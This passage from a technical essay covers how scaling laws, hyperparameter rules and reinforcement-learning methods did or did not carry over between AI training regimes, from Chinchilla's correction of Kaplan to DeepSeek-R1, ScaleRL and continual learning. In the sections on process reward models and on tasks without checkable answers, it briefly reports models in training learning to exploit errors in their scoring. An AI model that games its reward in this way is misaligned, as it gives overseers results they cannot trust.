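Gopher's data penalty was nearly five times its size penalty, so a smaller model trained on more text should do better with about the same computation. Chinchilla was such a model, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, more than seven points higher.

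### Kaplan's advice and its correction

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had published the first influential scaling laws for language models two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They also found that loss fell as a power law over many orders of magnitude. But for ten times more computation, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times more text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in computation, the model would be about 166 times larger under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

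Developers followed the first rule for two years. GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla's rule recommends about 20. The power law carried over to much larger models, but the advice about how to balance model size and data did not, even though the architecture and training method were essentially the same.

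Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall in the shorter ones. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing after another. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is the computation, their estimates of a on one dataset were:

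| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's methods | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning rate's fall to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no fall in the learning rate | 0.497 |

Hoffmann's figure was 0.50. Kaplan's was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size and 0.73 after it.

Kaplan's team had not counted the computation in the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This omission made little difference for large models but left out most of the computation in the smallest ones. The warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises, lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models needed extra text to get past it. The batches were also so big that small models got only a few hundred updates. The learning rate schedule, which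 Hoffmann had suspected was the cause, explained very little.

All three mistakes mattered most in the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the line through the results. Equal flaws in every run would only have moved the line up or down. Extrapolation then turned a modest change in slope into a large error. Builders who set up small runs of an unfamiliar system face the same danger, since they won't yet know which of their default settings suit only some sizes. Hoffmann's team also gave good advice, though they were largely wrong about why the earlier advice had failed.

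Builders soon moved away from the new advice too, this time because it left out the cost of running the model after training. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for much longer can be cheaper overall if many people use it. K2-Horizon's flagship was pretrained on about 630 tokens per active parameter. Chinchilla's formula can still help builders choose a model's size and training length, but they have to add the cost of use.

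The formula's constants are less reliable than its shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed Hoffmann's data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and repeated the fit. They got substantially different constants and found that the published ones described the data poorly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that Hoffmann's formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget on one dataset, while the valley method gives 73 billion on another. Even a model's size can be ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists one of Hoffmann's models as having 163 million parameters according to the original paper but 152 million according to the standard formula for counting them.

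A good fit does not guarantee a good forecast either. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's formula describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute, and the errors grew as the gap widened.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

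OpenAI made a much longer extrapolation successfully. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss came out very close. The formula was simpler than Chinchilla's:

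L = aC^b + c

Here b is negative and c is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. OpenAI had trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, so it only had to extend one curve. Chinchilla's formula has to predict the loss for every combination of size and data, including many that no builder would choose. This difference probably explains much of the contrast. It also limits what we can infer about a successor system from OpenAI's success, because the company first had to develop methods that behaved predictably at every size.

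OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Other abilities were harder to predict. One test asked whether a decision had been sensible given what the person knew at the time, even if it had turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Builders therefore could not learn everything they wanted to know about the finished model from a smooth loss curve.

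### Hyperparameter transfer

Builders must also choose hyperparameters before a large run. These are settings, such as the learning rate, that the model does not learn. The K2 Team found by experiment that the best learning rate fell with the square root of model size. Greg Yang and colleagues had already derived a closely related rule in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before. The Adam optimizer, from which AdamW comes, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the error signal is, and these moves tend to push the sum in the same direction. In a layer twice as wide, the same learning rate therefore changes the sum about twice as much. To keep the change constant, engineers should divide the learning rate of the inner layers by the increase in width:

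new learning rate = old learning rate × old width / new width

If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 8,192. Yang's team made related adjustments to the starting weights and the output layer. With a fixed number of layers, the parameter count grows with the square of the width, so the rule agrees with the one the K2 Team found.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used the same settings for a model of 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Engineers had relied on their feel for large runs to choose such settings, but could now choose them with a small experiment and some arithmetic.

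The derivation assumes very wide layers and starting weights drawn independently at random, and it covers only changes in width. Yang's team relied on experiments, not theory, for changes in depth, batch size and length of training. The rule also does not cover weight decay and similar settings, because their best values depend on the amount of data. SmolLM3's correlated starting weights broke the independence assumption, which anyone who had worked through the derivation would have known about.

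The rule also depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the same reasoning gives a learning rate for the inner layers that does not change with width, and Muon needs a third rule. An engineer who switched optimizers and still divided by the width would get the learning rate wrong, but could work out the right rule if they understood the reasoning behind the old one. For a successor with a new kind of layer, the derivation would probably be more useful than the rule.

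### Scaling laws for other designs

Some scaling regularities hold across quite different kinds of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Chinchilla's formula to diffusion language models and found that, as in Chinchilla, model size and data should grow at the same rate, with both exponents close to 0.50. But the best diffusion model for a given compute budget needed 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than Chinchilla's rule prescribes, and was correspondingly smaller. An engineer used to ordinary language models would have known which experiments to run and how to scale model size and data as the budget grew, but would have started with a model that was much too large.

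Choosing between designs is harder, because the best one at a small size may not be the best at a large size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues at Google, compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that their ranking changed with scale. The original transformer improved most steadily as models grew, although other designs beat it at some sizes. Performer, an early form of linear attention, gained much less from scale. Later versions of linear attention with better memory updates now make up most of Kimi K3, so Performer's result did not hold for linear attention in general, though it would have been reasonable to think so in 2022.

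In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured how much less computation newer language models need to reach the same loss as older ones. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with the computing budget.

The total gain over LSTMs, extrapolated to 2023 budgets, was about 3,360-fold. The move to the transformer accounted for 352-fold and Chinchilla's correction of Kaplan's advice on model size for 3.7-fold, together 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the mistake in Kaplan's advice as the one big exception to the general rule that builders had kept their transformers close to well tuned.

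Gundlach's transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation could be biased in the same way as Kaplan's. The team tuned the learning rate at each size but acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap and that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. If the team's main finding is right, some valuable methods may look useless, or even harmful, in an affordable experiment. Builders would then need large budgets both to discover which ideas work and to benefit from them.

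### How quickly recipes change

Estimates of the overall pace of progress suggest that builders' recipes are not stable, even though two changes explain most of the progress up to 2023 in Gundlach's account. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given result fell by nearly two thirds every year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put scores from many tests on one scale and compared them with training computation. By Epoch AI's summary, builders need about a sixth as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a recipe from two years ago would need about 36 times as much computation as a current one.

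The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including post-training. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily look efficient compared with those two. This is a good reason to prefer the lower estimate for leading builders.

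Even the lower estimate may exaggerate how much builders have changed their methods. Gundlach's team shows that the measured pace of progress depends heavily on the baseline. If builders kept training the same modern transformer, with a mixture of experts, on ever larger budgets, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two.

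Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure progress by comparing this year's methods with last year's, rather than with LSTMs. In Davidson's invented example, a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOPs to train a model that would have taken 10^26 with last year's methods, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company had kept to last year's 10^25 FLOPs, the gain would have been 2.5 times. On this view, growing compute inflates the estimate only moderately, and most of the measured improvement in methods is real. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

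*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that builders may have found methods that work best at large scale because budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might find other kinds of improvements. Builders' experience of what tends to work would then be less useful, because they acquired it while budgets were rising fast.

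Kaplan, whose 2020 advice Chinchilla corrected, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan still calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training computation. An outsider who used an old scaling law to predict their strength from that computation would have been badly wrong. Anthropic's engineers could avoid this error by fitting a new curve to each new training recipe.

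OpenAI's figures show that the trend in pretraining loss can change suddenly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a graph of the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test text was small and that the early part of the graph may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Extending the trend of 2022 to 2025 would have given a poor forecast for 2026. This does not show that a scaling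 law failed, because the graph does not separate the effects of larger budgets from those of better methods.

The same figures show that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to a finished model's capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, 149 against 137, according to 机器之心. A scaling law for pretraining could have predicted both losses correctly and still ranked the two models in the wrong order, because it doesn't account for what o3 learned through reinforcement learning.

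## Reinforcement learning for reasoning as a test of carry-over

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training one with reinforcement learning (RL), and other developers soon followed. This move to reasoning models is the best completed test of carry-over so far, because builders had to apply what they knew about predicting text to a different way of learning, and enough time has passed to see how they did. OpenAI gave no details of how it trained o1, so most of the public evidence comes from DeepSeek and from later experiments on open models.

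### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without any human demonstrations of reasoning. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differed. A program compared each final result with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave the answer a reward.

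The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to "What is 17 × 24?" and only one reaches the correct result, 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

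| Final result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

The algorithm then changes the weights. For every token in an answer it calculates a ratio:

ratio = probability under the new weights / probability when the model wrote the answer

The algorithm tries to increase the ratio multiplied by the advantage, averaged over all tokens. Tokens in the first answer therefore become more likely and tokens in the other three less likely. A limit on the ratio stops one lucky answer from changing the model too much. If a token in the correct answer had a probability of 0.30 and the limit is 20 per cent, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it above 0.36 before the model writes new answers. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a pointless detour in the correct answer becomes more likely too.

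If the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Builders therefore need questions that the current model gets right only some of the time, and they must keep changing them as the model improves.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses became much longer and it began to recheck its work, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

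### What builders could reuse

The results of RL depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek first tried RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which wrote longer answers, began to repeat themselves and hardly improved on AIME. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3 per cent after RL, compared with 7.9 per cent for its ordinary assistant version.

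*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) measured the link between pretraining and RL in chess, where the researchers could control all the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of written-out analysis, and then used RL on puzzles with one best move at each turn. Lower pretraining loss predicted a better score after a given amount of RL, and models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that lower pretraining loss also led to better results after RL in its Composer 2 model.

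Knowledge about pretraining therefore remained useful, but it was not enough on its own, since a ranking by pretraining loss would still put GPT-4.5 above o3.

Much of the large-scale engineering carried over as well. DeepSeek reused its method for dividing training work among chips. It also reused a component that predicts several tokens at once, which now sped up the generation of answers. But much of the work shifted to generating those answers. In a later study by Meta and several universities, a typical run used 64 chips to generate answers and 16 to learn from them. Training teams therefore needed the skills of engineers who knew how to run finished models efficiently for users.

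Experience with fine-tuning on demonstrations helped in some ways and hurt in others. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek collected a few thousand examples of clearer reasoning and started again by fine-tuning on them. An early version scored 71.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6, but its AIME score was 59.0, down from 77.9. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Further rounds of RL and fine-tuning produced the released model, R1, which scored 79.8 on AIME.

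Another old tool, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), worked only with a changed setting. Builders had long used PPO to train assistants on human preferences. It relies on a second network, the value model, to estimate the eventual reward of an unfinished answer, which is difficult when the model being trained may later reverse what it has written. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on these estimates. With the usual default, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test. With λ at 1.0, it nearly caught up, so an engineer who trusted the default would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm itself had stopped working.

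### Tree search and step-by-step rewards

Specialists in RL for games had other methods to offer, most famously tree search. AlphaGo explored many continuations of a game and used a value model to judge the resulting positions. DeepSeek tried something similar by dividing answers into parts and searching over possible next parts.

A chess position usually allows a few dozen moves, but a language model chooses each token from many thousands, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, and the search sometimes got stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step of the search, so its mistakes affected everything the main model learned from, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that was accurate enough. AlphaGo had improved by training its value model round after round,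 but DeepSeek could not reproduce that.

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the final result. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to tell whether one was correct. Models did not label the steps reliably enough, and people could not label enough of them. Scoring with a model also led to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit errors in the scoring. DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the reward model, which takes more computation and complicates the process.

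DeepSeek warns that its failures do not prove these methods can't work. Process reward models were good at picking the best of several finished answers, and tree search could improve a model's answers if a good value model already existed. The methods failed to make the model itself better over a long training run.

This result seems to count against reading Sutton's essay as a forecast, because search was one of the two methods he expected to keep improving with computation. A defender could reply that reasoning models do search, since within one long answer they try an approach, find that it fails and try another. DeepSeek describes RL as a way to improve this kind of search. On that view, the general idea of search carried over from games to language, but the specialised techniques for it did not.

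### ScaleRL

Builders had no scaling law for RL when they began to spend heavily on it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept 1,000 of the problems back, and measured how often the model solved those as training went on. They described the results with this curve:

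R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve looks like a stretched S.

Builders still fitted curves to low-compute runs, as they had in pretraining, but the power law they were used to would have misled them here. When the team fitted one to the first half of its longest run, leaving out the earliest part, the fit predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

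That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 and predicted the rest closely. It did the same for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, predicting results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. These forecasts were easier than they look, because most of the improvement had already happened. According to the published parameters, the smaller model had made 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by the end. Scout had made about 90 per cent by 16,000 and 98 per cent by 45,000. An early estimate of the ceiling is still useful, because a team can use it to judge when more of the same training is no longer worth paying for.

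The curves also help with a problem that builders already knew from pretraining, which is that the best method on a small budget may not be the best on a large one. Khatri and colleagues compared runs that allowed about 14,000 tokens per answer with runs that allowed about 32,000:

| | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 0.645 |

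Shorter answers give much faster progress at first, but on the fitted curves longer answers overtake them at roughly 30,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting pass rate. The team's main comparisons stopped at 16,000, so anyone choosing by the scores at that point would have picked the worse method for a large run. Small batches also looked better than large ones early on but then fell behind. Three repeated runs suggested that estimates of the ceiling are accurate to about 0.02, so a curve fitted early can reveal a difference of this size, though not a much smaller one.

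Several techniques other teams had adopted to improve final performance, such as penalties for very long answers, mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. The base model made a larger difference. Scout's ceiling was 0.71, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL computation.

The team combined the best existing methods in a recipe called ScaleRL. The team also learned to treat cut-off answers as a warning sign, because training usually became unstable when 10 to 15 per cent of answers reached the length limit before they were complete. This is why a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, the standard remedy for loss spikes in pretraining, was less dependable in reinforcement learning. With one version of the loss, it worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but failed repeatedly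 on Scout.

### A mismatch between two programs

One of the largest gains came from correcting a mismatch between the program that writes answers and the program that updates the weights. The same mismatch made one of Tang and colleagues' trials collapse. Rounding causes it, because the two programs do their arithmetic slightly differently even when their weights are identical.

Builders had little reason to worry about this during pretraining, which does not compare the two programs' probabilities. The RL update divides the training program's probability for each token by the generating program's. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.300 and the training program gives it 0.285, the ratio is 0.95 before any learning has taken place, so the algorithm behaves as if the model had already changed.

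MiniMax found the mismatch was especially large in the model's last layer, so its engineers switched that layer to more precise 32-bit arithmetic in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues tested this fix on their basic recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Without the fix, a team might reasonably have concluded that its model could not learn to solve more than about half the problems.

However, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had adopted the rest of ScaleRL, which uses a more stable version of the loss. On Scout, the fix helped again. An engineer who had learned only that "32-bit arithmetic raises the ceiling" would have been right in two of these three cases. Both programs had worked well enough in their old roles, but a new link between them caused the trouble, as with Kasper's gap mechanism.

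Cursor also ran into problems during large-scale RL for Composer 2.5. It found them with the help of AI monitoring tools and concluded that RL at this scale requires increasing care.

### Beyond mathematics

ScaleRL's forecasts concern problems similar to those the model trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts hold in other domains. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The full run took nearly twice as much computation as the first 200 steps.

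The forecasts stayed close to the results in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The two fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one also trained on coding levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Builders who have only early results may therefore not know which formula to trust, and the choice matters more for longer forecasts.

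Gains also spread unevenly to other tasks. Training on the same mathematics problems shifted the performance of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding coding problems improved performance on coding, but not on every other task. Experience with one model family is therefore a weak guide to how the same training will affect another, even when both are transformers of similar size.

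### Whether RL adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use abilities it already has. This matters for carry-over because, if the abilities already exist in the base model, builders can learn a lot about a future reasoning model by studying its base model carefully.

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Consider an invented test with two problems:

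| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can now solve fewer problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models across several model families in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the RL-trained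 models used.

A model may reach the right number by luck if it has enough attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass every test, and the result was similar there.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods don't take a model beyond the limits of its base model, though they think better methods might. They found that training on a stronger model's answers does extend those limits. DeepSeek's results fit this. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0 per cent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, while the same base model reached 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers instead.

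There is also evidence that RL can do more. Shen and colleagues found that, on hard chess puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, but also strengthened some wrong ones. Khatri and colleagues cite the ProRL project, which reported that longer RL led a small model to new strategies. Epoch AI argues that RL has let models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, however much extra computation they were given when they were run.

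*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in three model families, both when models get one attempt at a problem and when they get 256. Its method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives targeted guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. These gains are weaker evidence for RL alone, because the new reasoning may come from the teacher, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

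Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3 usually solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts after RL, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

To find out why, the team collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7 per cent of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

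That does not prove that RL created those strategies. A strategy that the base model used 4 per cent of the time would be missing from a sample of 16 answers more often than not. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that changing how often a system uses its existing strategies can produce both results. The system solves fewer problems within a large number of attempts if RL suppresses a strategy that some problems need, and more if RL makes a rare but valid strategy common.

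Reweighting seems the better explanation for most of these results, but the difference between a new ability and a very rare one depends partly on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. If a model uses a strategy once in 10,000 attempts and RL makes it routine, most users would reasonably call that a new ability. Sampling a base model hundreds of times is still a good way for builders to anticipate what RL will bring out, but it will work less well for longer RL runs, which have more time to build one rare strategy on another.

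### How severe the test was

Builders adapted quickly. When DeepSeek-R1 was released, it was only 130 days behind the leading proprietary model by Raschka's measure, even though OpenAI had not published its method. But the change was small in some ways. DeepSeek kept the same network and started from a base model it already had, developers had already used RL to train assistants on human preferences, and the first tasks had answers that a program could check.

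At first, RL added little to the cost of training. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent as much computation as its pretraining. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1.01 times as much to train as their base models. It attributes most of their improvement to much longer reasoning (about 30 times longer in its example), which RL had taught them to use productively. Builders therefore also had to plan for each use of the model to cost much more.

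RL's share has grown since then. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described the leading laboratories as intensely focused on scaling RL further. It is unclear how large the share has become at those laboratories, and Epoch AI describes the available data on RL scaling as thin.

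Shen and colleagues' 2026 figures cover only chess. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to spend on RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Those percentages are not a guide to the right split for a frontier model, but they give a reason to expect the share to keep rising. RL's share also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or arithmetic. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining and only 5 to 20 per cent in RL, so RL takes up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic.

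Some of the builders' know-how failed even this fairly mild test. The power law gave the wrong ceiling, a standard PPO setting made a workable algorithm look poor, and rounding differences that had been harmless became a serious obstacle. These failures mostly concerned how the stages and programs of training affected one another, while knowledge of the network and of pretraining held up well. Such interactions would probably cause more problems in a successor that learned mostly through RL.

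Tasks without checkable answers would be harder still. DeepSeek applied RL to general helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage, because longer training on scores from a model tended to produce reward hacking. It considers large-scale RL an unsolved problem for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable reward.

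## Systems that keep learning after release

Reinforcement learning changed how models learn, but their learning still stops at release. In 2026 several well-known researchers founded companies on the view that continual learning, or learning after release, needs a new kind of system. Others think today's models can get most of the benefit from longer contexts, written notes and frequent retraining. If they are right, far more of the builders' know-how will carry over.

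### Context, fine-tuning and forgetting

A model can use new information immediately if it is in the context, the text the model is currently processing. For example, a lawyer can paste in a firm's drafting rules and get a contract that follows them. But the context has limited room, and the information has no effect once it is removed. A million-token context holds about 33 days of someone's work at 30,000 tokens a day. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

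Fine-tuning on new examples has a lasting effect because it changes the weights, but training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it. The greater problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the model learned earlier.

A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 2. It now has to learn that (1, 1) should give 4:

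| | Weights | Answer to (1, 0), should be 2 | Answer to (1, 1), should be 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first example | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| After ordinary training on the second | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| After training only w₂ on the second | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |

Ordinary training raises both weights equally, because both contributed to the error. The model then gets the new example right but the old one wrong. The last row fits both examples, so the model had enough capacity for them. The damage came from changing a weight that the old example relied on.

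To measure forgetting, researchers test the old skill twice:

forgetting = old-skill score before the new training − old-skill score after it

An engineer who tested only the new skill would miss any loss of older ones. Mixing old examples in with the new ones usually helps preserve those skills, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Some factories cannot do that, because their machines generate too much data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning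 can therefore already be useful for a narrow prediction task, but a general assistant's work is much more varied and is not divided into labelled batches.

### The case for a new kind of system

Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) would lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Scaling RL proved less powerful than he had expected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He now thinks AGI also requires continual learning and the ability to perceive more than text, but he still expects it by 2029.

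Tworek complains that models cannot recover from failure because they have no good way to update their knowledge afterward. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. A reasoning model can notice an error and try again within one answer, but it starts the next task with the same weights.

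Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had worked on pretraining for Google's Gemini models. The company says it is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL, and architectures that scale better than transformers. In August it was seeking up to $500 million, according to a securities filing reported by Axios (2026).

Anil also objects that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. An ordinary transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. Behrouz and colleagues tested a related weakness with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. The transformer they tested scored 46 per cent on one group of strings and zero on another. Their design, Hope, scored 100 per cent on both, but so did an LSTM, so this ability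 does not require a new invention. A reasoning model can also write out its steps, as it can with chained lookups.

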